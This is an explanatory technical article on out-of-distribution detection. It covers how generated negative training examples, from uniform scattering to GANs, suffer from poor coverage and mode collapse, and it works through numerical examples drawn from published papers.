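# Mode collapse in generated outliers and how to diversify negative training examples for out-of-distribution detection

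## What are training outliers, and why generate them instead of scattering them at random?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike those a system learned from. The data the system learned to handle are called normal, or in-distribution, and inputs from any other source are OOD. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and one-class classification are older names for closely related problems. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) lists many uses, including fraud detection, industrial fault detection and medical diagnosis. Neural networks need OOD detection because they often give confident answers to inputs that have no right answer. For example, *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee et al., 2017) reports that a network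 trained to read handwritten digits will often assign 91% probability to some digit when its input is random noise.

Some detectors train only on normal data, while others also train on outliers, which are negative examples that stand in for the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs the detector may receive later. How well these detectors work depends heavily on where the outliers come from and how much of the range of possible OOD inputs they cover.

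### A detector and its two metrics

For a network that reads house numbers from street photographs, the normal data are images of digits in ten classes, and letters, emoji and pictures of dogs are OOD inputs. The network computes ten raw numbers, called logits, for each image, and a softmax function turns them into ten probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability can serve as a score. A detector accepts the image as normal if the score reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. Developers usually set the threshold using normal data, since those are the data they have.

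Suppose twenty normal test images get these scores: ten get 0.99, six get 0.90, three get 0.70, and one smudged digit gets 0.40. Five OOD images get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.70 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal images, which is 95%, and two of the five OOD images. The share of OOD images accepted at this threshold is the FPR95, which is 40% here, and lower is better.

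The second metric, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random OOD input. The example has 100 such pairs. The OOD image at 0.95 scores below ten normal images, the one at 0.80 below sixteen, those at 0.60 and 0.50 below nineteen each, and the one at 0.30 below all twenty. The normal image therefore scores higher in 84 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Random guessing would give 50%.

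Lower detection scores are better in some papers, and higher scores are better in others. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports FPR95, the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs caught when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones, so 39.1% in their tables is an FPR95 of 60.9%.

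### Three ways to train on outliers

The confidence loss of Lee and colleagues keeps the ten classes and adds a penalty for confidence on outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on normal data. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the predicted probabilities on an outlier are from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every class the same probability. An outlier adds nothing to this term if the classifier gives each digit 10%, but adds 1.85 before weighting if it gives one digit 91% and each of the others 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which differs from this penalty only by a constant and so gives the same gradients.

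A reject class is the more obvious device. The network gets an extra output, number $K+1$, and training treats "outlier" as one more label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[-\log P(K{+}1\mid x)\big]$$

With a single normal class, this is binary classification between normal examples and outliers. With many classes, a narrow set of outliers can affect the two losses differently, and only experiments can show which loss works better.

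The energy loss works on the logits. For logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

(with the temperature, a scaling constant, set to 1), and it is low when at least one logit is large. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits and energy keeps it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example from a network whose normal data were CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The largest probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, an OOD input for this network. Their energies were $-11.19$ and $-7.11$, much easier to tell apart. In training, the loss widens that gap with two margins:

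$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

With $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$, a normal input at energy $-20$ gets a penalty of 9 and an outlier at $-12$ gets a penalty of 49, while a normal input below $-23$ or an outlier above $-5$ gets none. $m_{\text{in}}$ has to be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$. The candidate values printed in the paper are the other way round, which would leave a wide band of energies where neither kind of input is penalized, so the two lists are probably swapped.

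The same experiments suggest how much training on outliers helps. Without outliers, the CIFAR-10 network had an average FPR95 over six OOD test sets of 51.0% with the largest-probability score and 33.0% with the energy score. Fine-tuning on outliers lowered the average to 8.5% with the uniform-probability penalty and 3.3% with the energy loss.

### Where the outliers come from

Those outliers were real photographs from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Training on a collected set like this is called outlier exposure, after the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. They found in 2018 that it raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The collection that supplies the negatives for training is called the auxiliary pool.

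Collected data have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to scrape, curate or download them, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, and has to remove whatever belongs to the normal data. For some tasks, data from the web are also of little use. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random natural images "not very informative" as outliers for MVTec-AD, a set of manufactured products with defects. Such images don't resemble a scratch on a metal part, so a detector can learn to tell them apart from images of the part without learning anything about scratches.

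So a developer may prefer to generate the outliers. One way is to generate whole inputs, such as images or sentences. Crude versions of this fail. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Another way is to generate synthetic vectors in feature space, the space of a network's internal vectors, where inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. The developer places the synthetic vectors away from the vectors of normal data, and only the layers after the feature space learn from them.

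### Uniform scattering

The oldest method fills the space around the normal data with points drawn uniformly at random and calls them outliers. It needs neither a pool nor a generative model. Ruff and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as the default assumption about anomalies when nothing is known about them, and several classical methods make this assumption implicitly.

Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, studied the case where only normal examples are available. Their classifier encloses the normal data in a flexible boundary with two parameters to tune. Normal data alone is not enough to tune them, because a boundary that encloses the entire space never rejects a normal input. Tax and Duin therefore scattered artificial outliers around the data and minimised the average of two errors: the share of normal data rejected and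 the share of outliers accepted. The share of outliers accepted estimates the volume inside the boundary, so minimising it tightens the boundary.

They used the scattered points for tuning and also considered training an ordinary two-class classifier on them. The requirements for doing so still apply. The points must surround the normal data in every direction. The classifier must form a closed boundary, so that it rejects inputs far from the normal data. It must also tolerate scattered points that land among the normal data and a large imbalance between the two classes.

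Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, gave the two-class version a theory. Let $h(x)$ be the density of normal data at $x$ relative to the density of the scattered points, and call an input abnormal when $h(x)\le\rho$ for some chosen level $\rho$. Label the normal points $+1$ with total weight $s=1/(1+\rho)$ and the scattered points $-1$ with weight $1-s$. The probability of the label $+1$ at $x$ is then

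$$\eta(x)=\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s},$$

and a line of algebra shows that it exceeds one half exactly when $h(x)>\rho$. The best possible classifier of normal against scattered points is therefore also the best detector of the sparse region. For a suitable support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, Steinwart and colleagues proved that the error approaches the minimum as the numbers of normal and scattered points grow together without limit.

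The proof works for scattered points drawn from any known distribution, uniform or not. Changing the distribution changes $h$, and therefore what the detector should treat as abnormal. Steinwart and colleagues add that their justification holds only for this sampling plan and that other heuristic plans may lead to bad performance.

### What happens in ten dimensions

The guarantee is about unlimited numbers of points, and a small calculation shows how much that hides. Let the normal data fill a ball of radius 1 in the middle of a cube of side 4, and scatter a million points evenly over the cube. The useful ones are the boundary outliers, those just outside the ball, say within 0.1 of its surface. Their expected number in $d$ dimensions is

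$$10^6\cdot\frac{V_d\,(1.1^d-1)}{4^d},\qquad V_d=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.

| Dimensions | Points inside the ball | Points within 0.1 outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196,000 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000001 |

In two dimensions, 41,000 of the scattered points fall near the edge of the normal region. In ten dimensions, only about four do, and in twenty, one would have to scatter about seven trillion points to expect one there. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly all the points land far from the ball of normal data, where almost any boundary separates them from it, so they don't determine where the boundary should lie close to the ball.

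Much of the waste is in the corners of the cube. In ten dimensions, if the million points are instead spread evenly in a ball of radius 2, which just fits inside the cube, about 1,600 points land in the thin shell, up from four points. Tax and Duin proposed scattering points in a ball fitted around the data, and tested this on image patches of one texture against patches of another. With 12 features per patch, the detector tuned on points from a ball accepted 15.6% of the real patches of the other texture, while the one tuned on points from a box accepted 50.7%. The detectors were not equally strict, since the ball-tuned one rejected 6.5% of normal patches and the box-tuned one 1.6%. But the box caused the looser boundary. That boundary accepted only 0.01% of the scattered points, so tuning could gain almost nothing by tightening it.

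Sampling from the ball has the same problem in higher dimensions. With 160 features, every point from the ball fell outside the boundary, and the detector accepted 41.9% of the other texture. In the worked example, the count for a ball of radius 2 falls from 1,600 to about five in twenty dimensions.

Uniform scattering can look effective when the test outliers are uniform too. Steinwart and colleagues trained a detector on network traffic with 12 features and 10,000 uniform points, and it did better than a one-class support vector machine at nearly all settings. However, they counted errors on fresh points from the same uniform distribution. By that measure, a detector in the ten-dimensional example that accepts everything out to radius 1.1 makes only about four extra mistakes in a million, although it misses every OOD input in the shell.

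Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* that the number of points needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially with the dimension. They also note that points far from the real data have no effect on the boundary, so most of the points would be wasted.

### Closeness and coverage

Lee and colleagues made the same point in a two-dimensional experiment. Their normal data were two Gaussian clusters, one per class. They trained a small network with the confidence loss and 100 outliers, changing only the box from which they drew the outliers. When the box had sides of length 100 and covered the whole space considered, the network stayed overconfident in regions near the normal data that contained no normal data. When the box had sides of length 40, the network was confident only on the normal data. Its confidence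 was low even in the far parts of the larger box, where it had seen no outliers.

The smaller box has 16% of the area, so the same 100 points lie about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues expect that enough points from the large box would give the same result as the small one. The experiment suggests to them that low confidence at the boundary may spread outwards, in which case a limited number of outliers would be best placed near the normal data. The experiment is a single two-dimensional illustration, shown as pictures without error rates. They offer the spreading as an intuition and don't prove that a deep network on images behaves this way.

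Outliers need to be close to the normal data, but they also need good coverage, which is the share of the relevant region outside the normal data that has outliers near it. Coverage is easy to overlook in this experiment because the points from both boxes lay on every side of the clusters. If all 100 had been crowded against one side, they would have been close but left the other sides open. Measuring coverage requires defining the relevant region and how close an outlier must be to count as near. For example, if the region is a thin ring around a disc and the outliers sit densely along a quarter of the ring, coverage is about 25%.

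A test on real images in the same paper shows the effect of poor coverage. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as the only training outliers, FPR95 on new house-number images fell from 86.3% to 0.2%. The network became slightly worse at flagging other photographs, with FPR95 rising from 86.0% to 89.5% on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, and from 86.4% to 90.1% on Tiny ImageNet. It still accepted nearly all random noise, where FPR95 only fell from 97.2% to 96.7%. Lee and colleagues attributed this to the house numbers not covering the other test sets. When they swapped the roles, using the varied CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for the narrower set of house numbers, FPR95 on scenes fell from 53.7% to 0.0%.

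Complete coverage is unattainable even for outliers that lie exactly on the boundary. To have an outlier within distance 0.5 of every point on the surface of a unit ball takes 7 outliers in two dimensions, at least about 4,800 in ten, and at least nine million in twenty. Every working detector must therefore generalise to regions where it had no training outliers, and sometimes it does so very well. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also detected emoji and street-view letters, and that a small fraction of their 80 million images was enough. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* calls it a "deceptively reasonable" intuition that a classifier trained on unrepresentative outliers must fail, but concedes that outlier exposure has trouble when the normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies subtle. That fits the CIFAR-10 result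 and suggests that coverage matters only slightly for telling digits from photographs, and much more for telling ten kinds of object from all other objects.

### Generators and mode collapse

A generative model promises closeness without the waste of uniform scattering, because it can learn where the normal data lie. The model that researchers tried first for this purpose on images was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an artificial input $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an input and estimates the probability that it is real. Training plays them against each other on one objective:

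$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

One step adjusts the weights of $D$ to raise its estimate on normal data and lower it on generated inputs. The next adjusts the weights of $G$ to bring the estimate on generated inputs back up. Repeating these two steps many times moves the generated inputs towards the normal data.

Generated points are useful outliers while they are still approaching the normal data. Liu, Li and colleagues use the discriminator $D$ as the detector. Early in training, the generated points lie far from the normal data and $D$ separates the two with a rough boundary. As the points move closer, the boundary tightens. Lee and colleagues train a classifier, separate from the discriminator, jointly with the generator. They add a term to the generator's loss that favours inputs the classifier labels with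 low confidence.

A well-known defect of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random vectors $z$ into nearly the same few outputs. The name comes from the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. For example, a GAN trained on all ten digits might produce only ones and sevens. When a GAN generates outliers to train a detector, mode collapse can make those outliers bunch together too. Liu, Li and colleagues describe potential outliers gathering inside or close to only part of the real data, and warn that the detector may then give wrong results.

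That description concerns a missing part of the normal data, but an outlier generator can also miss part of the space outside the normal data. For example, the normal data might form two separate clusters. One generator surrounds the first cluster with outliers but places none near the second. Another places outliers near both clusters, but only on the left, which leaves the right side of each without outliers. Counting the clusters that have outliers nearby would reveal the first generator's gap but not the second's.

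Covering the normal distribution can conflict with covering the space outside it. A GAN that works perfectly reproduces every mode of the normal distribution, so its samples cover none of the space outside. The usual tests for mode collapse compare generated samples with normal ones, so a good result is no evidence that a set of outliers is varied in the way a detector needs. Coverage of the outside is also harder to check because there is no known set of classes to look for, such as the ten digits.

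## Why does a generator trained to make outliers produce a narrow set?

Lee and colleagues designed a GAN to place outliers along the edge of the normal data. One objective covers its generator $G$, its discriminator $D$ and the classifier $P_\theta$ that later serves as the detector:

$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{classification}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]}_{\text{shared penalty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]}_{\text{GAN part}}$$

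Here $\mathbb{E}_G$ is an average over generated outliers. The classification part and the shared penalty form the confidence loss, which trains the classifier. The GAN part trains the discriminator. The generator trains on both the shared penalty and the GAN part, which should pull its outputs in opposite directions. The penalty is large where the classifier is confident, so it moves outliers away from the normal data. Lee and colleagues expect the GAN part to keep the outliers from moving too far away, because a discriminator easily recognises distant ones.

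Each training round first updates the discriminator and the generator as in an ordinary GAN, but with $\beta$ times the penalty on the generator's outputs added to the generator's loss. It then updates the classifier to lower the confidence loss on labelled normal inputs and newly generated outliers.

The discriminator's update raises the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to say that these updates must converge because they steadily lower it.

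The method still improved detection without using any real outliers. The main test used VGGNet, a 13-layer convolutional network, with LSUN scenes as OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, the share of scenes detected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% with CIFAR-10 as normal data, and from 46.3% to 98.9% with SVHN house numbers. The table gives FPR95 for all the pairs.

| Normal data | OOD inputs | Classifier trained without outliers | Joint training with the GAN |
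|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 9.9% |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| House numbers | LSUN scenes | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 60.9% |

These figures are probably optimistic. Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each OOD set, and reported the best test result for each method. A developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't tune that way.

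### The GAN part ignores how outliers are spread

Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal data and $q(x)$ the density of generated outliers. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator maximises $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ at every $x$, which gives $D^*=p/(p+q)$. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, put this back into the GAN part and obtained

$$V(q)=\int\Big[p\log\frac{p}{p+q}+q\log\frac{q}{p+q}\Big]dx=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)-\log 4.$$

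JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that it runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$ for distributions that don't overlap. With natural logarithms, $V$ therefore runs from $-1.39$ to 0. The result requires an unrestricted discriminator, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states, but a real discriminator is a network of limited size.

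The consequence for outliers takes only a few lines to derive. The derivation is original here and not taken from these papers. Let $S$ be the region where $p$ is above zero, and suppose the generator puts a share $m$ of its outputs outside $S$. There $p=0$, so the first term in the integral vanishes and the second becomes $q\log(q/q)=0$. Only the integral over $S$ remains:

$$V(q)=\int_S\Big[p\log\frac{p}{p+q}+q\log\frac{q}{p+q}\Big]dx.$$

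The outputs outside $S$ affect this integral only through their total, because they leave a share $1-m$ for the inside. For instance, if the outputs inside $S$ have the same distribution as the normal data, then

$$V=(1-m)\log(1-m)-(2-m)\log(2-m).$$

This is $-1.39$ when all outputs are inside, $-0.95$ when half are, and 0 when none are. The formula does not include the positions of the outliers, so a thousand copies of one outlier score 0, the same as a thousand outliers spread evenly around the normal data.

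The GAN part penalises a generator for missing half of the normal data, but not for missing half of the region outside it. If the normal data form two equal clusters and the generator reproduces only one, $V$ rises from $-1.39$ to $-0.95$.

The adversarial loss doesn't favour closeness to the normal data either, as long as the discriminator is optimal. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that when two distributions lie on thin surfaces, the divergence between them stays at $\log 2$ however close they are, unless the surfaces happen to line up. The pull towards the normal data that Lee and colleagues rely on must therefore come from the discriminator's imperfections. A real discriminator's output changes gradually from one input to the next, so inputs near the normal data tend to get higher estimates of being real.

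The derivation is exact when the normal data have a sharp edge. When their density fades gradually, spreading the outliers out still lowers $V$ slightly. For example, about 1.1% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies more than three standard deviations from its centre. If all the outliers lie in that region, their arrangement can change $V$ by at most 0.06, and $V$ is lowest when they follow the fading density of the normal data.

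### The shared penalty favours places where the classifier is already unsure

The classifier lowers the penalty by becoming less confident where the outliers are, while the generator lowers the same penalty by moving the outliers to where the classifier is less confident.

A digit classifier might give every digit a probability of 10% for inputs to the left of the normal data, but give one digit 91% and the others 1% each for inputs to the right. Correcting its overconfidence on the right requires outliers there. However, an outlier on the right adds $1.85\beta$ to the generator's loss, while one on the left adds nothing. The generator's updates therefore tend to move outliers to the left, where the classifier has nothing more to learn from them, and few remain on the right.

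Lee and colleagues note that once the classifier is unsure everywhere outside the normal data, the penalty is close to zero for any set of outliers. They expect the GAN term to then determine where the outliers lie. But with an optimal discriminator, the GAN term is also flat outside the normal data, so neither term would differ between a varied set and a narrow one.

One can also work out what the ideal generator would do against a fixed classifier. This calculation too is original here. Write $K(x)$ for the penalty at $x$, assume an optimal discriminator, and set the derivative of the generator's loss with respect to $q(x)$ equal to a constant. Wherever $p$ is above zero, this gives

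$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}=a\,e^{-\beta K(x)},$$

where the constant $a$ makes $q$ add up to one. Suppose the normal data have a sharp edge, and the classifier gives one of ten classes 99% on normal data and every class 10% elsewhere. The penalty is then 3.82 on normal data and 0 outside. With $\beta=1$, 2.2% of the generator's outputs stay among the normal data and the rest leave. With $\beta$ below 0.18, all of them stay. So $\beta$ controls how many outputs leave the normal data, but has no influence on which side they go to.

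*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar diagnosis without the algebra. It argues that a loss that sends outliers to regions of low confidence doesn't necessarily make them follow the whole boundary. A natural alternative is to make the generator seek high confidence instead. According to *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) reversed the objectives for the outliers. Another alternative is to add a term that pushes outliers apart, which Lee and colleagues tried and left as an option.

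### Alternating updates can pile the outputs up

Even a GAN that only imitates normal data can collapse, because its networks are trained in alternation. Each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, and in joint training the classifier too, so the generator's loss is an average of $\log(1-D(x))+\beta K(x)$ over its outputs. Suppose the expression equals $-0.2$ at one place, $-0.5$ at another and $-0.9$ at a third. Outputs spread evenly over the three places average $-0.53$, while outputs that all sit at the third average $-0.9$. The generator can therefore minimize its loss by putting all its outputs at a single point.

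*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) makes this observation about ordinary GANs and calls each generator update "a partial collapse" towards such a point. *A Novel Framework for Selection of Generative Adversarial Networks for an Application* (Motwani and Parmar, 2020) traces the problem to the discriminator judging each sample separately, so that neither network benefits from variety. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator would map too many random vectors to the same output.

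Updating the discriminator can move the concentrated outputs without spreading them out. The discriminator lowers its estimate where the outputs are concentrated, the generator moves them to a place with a higher estimate, and the discriminator then lowers its estimate there too. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players who keep adjusting to each other's last move never settle. They trained a standard GAN on eight small clusters arranged in a circle. Its outputs moved from cluster to cluster, and it never gave substantial probability to more than one at a time.

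A weak discriminator makes collapse worse. In another experiment, Metz and colleagues combined three handwritten digits in each image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced 628 of them on average when its discriminator was half the size of the generator, and 31 when it was a quarter of the generator's size.

Forgetting helps keep such cycles going. The discriminator trains only on the generator's current outputs, so later updates can erase what it learned about earlier ones. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) conjectures that this lets a collapsed generator return to places it has already left. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) observed this forgetting on data with eight clusters arranged in a circle. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified points generated at step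 3,000 as real.

The plots also show why the generated points stayed clustered. The discriminator's estimate rose with distance from these points, whether or not there were normal data in that direction. The points all got nearly the same push, so they moved as a group without spreading.

Thanh-Tung and Tran found similar behaviour on images of digits. For each real image they plotted, the discriminator's estimate fell along a random line through the image at step 100,000 and rose along the same line at step 200,000. Architecture also mattered, since convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces forgot less than fully connected networks trained on digits.

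In *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, Mangalam and Garg (2021) tested whether newer GANs avoid collapse. They passed clusters of points from a plane through increasingly complicated functions. The functions were invertible, so they could still see which clusters the generator had missed. The original GAN lost more than a quarter of the clusters at the three hardest of five levels, with either of two optimisers. At the hardest level, all five methods they tried, including their own, lost more than a quarter.

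All of these experiments used GANs that imitate normal data, and none included a penalty on confidence, so they are relevant to outliers only because the training procedure is shared. In joint training, forgetting could also affect a third network, the classifier, because it too sees only newly generated outliers. If those outliers move around the normal data during training, the classifier may forget one side while it learns another. But a classifier that remembered every side could end up well trained even if the outliers were narrow at every moment, so the final outliers alone don't show everything it has learned from.

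A very good discriminator can also leave the generator with too little gradient to learn from. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if $D$ and its slopes are within $\epsilon$ of a perfect discriminator, the gradient that the GAN part passes to the generator is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the generator's weights. With $\epsilon=0.01$, that bound is about 1% of $M$. Such discriminators are easy to obtain. When they froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps.

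The theorem concerns the loss $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, which Lee and colleagues use in their printed algorithm. Once its gradient fades, the outliers move mainly because of the shared penalty, which pushes them towards places where the classifier is already unsure. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives stronger gradients early in training. Arjovsky and Bottou report that training with that loss also tends to be unstable.

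### A short random input limits what the generator can reach

The size of the generator's random input also limits the dimension of the set of outputs it can produce, whatever loss is used. If the input is a single number, a smooth generator can only trace a curve. With two numbers it can cover a surface, and with $k$ numbers it reaches a set of at most $k$ dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks built from common layers. Continuity alone would not guarantee it, because some continuous curves fill a square.

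Many image GANs generate each image from far fewer random numbers than the image has pixel values. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of a 64 by 64 pixel image determined by 100 random numbers. The images such a generator can make form a set of at most 100 dimensions in a space of at least 4,096.

*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) points out that a powerful discriminator can separate generated images from natural ones by labelling only a tiny region around the generator's outputs as fake, without learning anything about natural images. If generated outliers cover only a narrow set, a classifier with a reject class could similarly learn to reject only inputs close to them and miss other out-of-distribution inputs.

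A thin set of outliers can still have good coverage. A curve can come near every point of a sphere if it winds tightly enough, like yarn around a ball, but the length it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. To pass within 0.1 of every point on the surface of a unit ball in $d$ dimensions, a curve needs a length of roughly $2\pi/0.1^{\,d-2}$, which is about 63 in three dimensions and 630 million in ten. To trace such a curve, the generator would have to turn tiny changes in its input into enormous changes in its output, and networks don't easily learn functions that steep.

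Normal images are also thought to lie close to a thin surface, which makes the region to cover smaller but doesn't remove the problem. In an autoencoder method for making outliers, Vernekar and colleagues modelled handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels with an eight-dimensional surface. At each point on that surface, 776 perpendicular directions lead away from the normal data. An input that lies off the surface in any of these directions may be OOD, and a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input cannot produce every combination of directions.

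### Toy experiments with and without a head start

Lee and colleagues plotted an example in which the generated outliers follow the boundary of the normal data. The normal data were two Gaussian clusters in a plane, and the generator took 100 random numbers as input, far more than the two it needed. An ordinary GAN put its points in the dense middle of the clusters, while their new GAN put them around the edges.

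Vernekar and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues had already trained the classifier in this demonstration with the confidence loss, using outliers scattered over a box around the clusters. The classifier therefore gave low-confidence predictions on every side of the clusters before the generator began to learn. A developer who had such outliers would have little need for the generator. Lee and colleagues also trained the classifier beforehand in the demonstration on handwritten digits, using Gaussian noise as the outliers. The generator's outputs in that demonstration looked less like digits than those of an ordinary GAN, although some still resembled new digits.

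Vernekar and colleagues then trained all three networks together from the start. Their normal data were two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$. After much tuning, the outliers lay close to the normal data but left parts of the boundary uncovered. They were also less diverse, and Vernekar and colleagues judged them ineffective at improving detection.

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the test in three dimensions in their later paper. The normal data came from two opposite parts of a sphere's surface, one for each class. The outliers were again close to the data but missed much of the boundary.

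The formula for the ideal generator may explain both pictures. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the clusters are like those in the plane. Suppose also that the classifier gives one class 99% on the normal data and on half of the region beyond three standard deviations, and gives each class 50% on the other half. The ideal generator then puts about 550 outliers where the classifier is unsure for every one it puts on the half where the classifier is overconfident. With a head start, the classifier is unsure on both halves, and the ideal generator puts equal numbers of outliers on each.

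In the ideal game, the rare outliers on the overconfident half would gradually lower the classifier's confidence there, which would attract more outliers. Real training may never reach that point, because its steps are noisy, its networks are limited, and the generator may produce no outliers on that half at all. Neither group tested this explanation. A test could give the classifier a head start on one side only and count how many outliers end up on each side.

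The toy experiments show that the joint objective doesn't guarantee coverage and that gaps can appear even in a low-dimensional input space. But the evidence consists of pictures, with no measure of coverage or count of failed runs, so it can't show how often the method fails or how large the gaps usually are.

It also can't show what happens with images. Vernekar and colleagues infer that coverage is even harder in higher dimensions, and the growing length of the winding curve supports this. But image GANs use convolutional networks, which forgot less in the experiment on faces. A classifier may also generalise from a few outliers to sides where it has seen none.

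The image results of Lee and colleagues could come from outliers with either good or narrow coverage. With house numbers as normal data, the detector missed only 1.1% of the scenes. Good coverage would explain that, but narrow outliers might also be enough to tell digits from scenes. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it missed 60.9%. Gaps in the boundary could cause that, but so could a weak classifier, and this one classified only 81% of normal test images correctly.

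## How is narrowness measured, and what does it cost the detector?

Researchers can check whether a generator's outliers were narrow by examining them directly or by searching for OOD inputs that the trained detector accepts. Detection rates alone can't show this.

### Counting distinct outputs

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a GAN can make. They used the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. The same reasoning works backwards. If half of all batches of $s$ outputs contain a duplicate, and every output is equally likely, the number of distinct outputs is about

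$$N\approx\frac{s^2}{2\ln 2}.$$

For batches of 200, this gives roughly 29,000. Arora and Zhang use the simpler rule $s^2$, which gives 40,000.

Two GAN images almost never match pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and then checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. They tested a GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. At least half of its batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate, so by the formula it could make at most about 115,000 different faces, fewer than the number of photographs it was trained on.

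The estimated number of different images can vary widely within one generator. When a GAN was trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels, duplicates appeared half the time in batches of 500 aeroplanes, but in batches of only 50 cars. These batch sizes correspond to about 180,000 different aeroplanes and 1,800 different cars. In a separate test on faces, the estimate rose almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

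*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the formula assumes all outputs are equally likely. If a single output has a probability of 10%, it appears at least twice in 61% of batches of 20, even if the generator can make millions of others. Arora and Zhang would still count such a generator as a failure. The test also needs sharp images. It didn't work on faces from a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, because they were too blurry for anyone to judge whether two were the same.

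The bigger problem is that the count doesn't depend on where the outliers are. A generator could make 29,000 different outliers that all lie on one side of the normal data.

### Measuring spread

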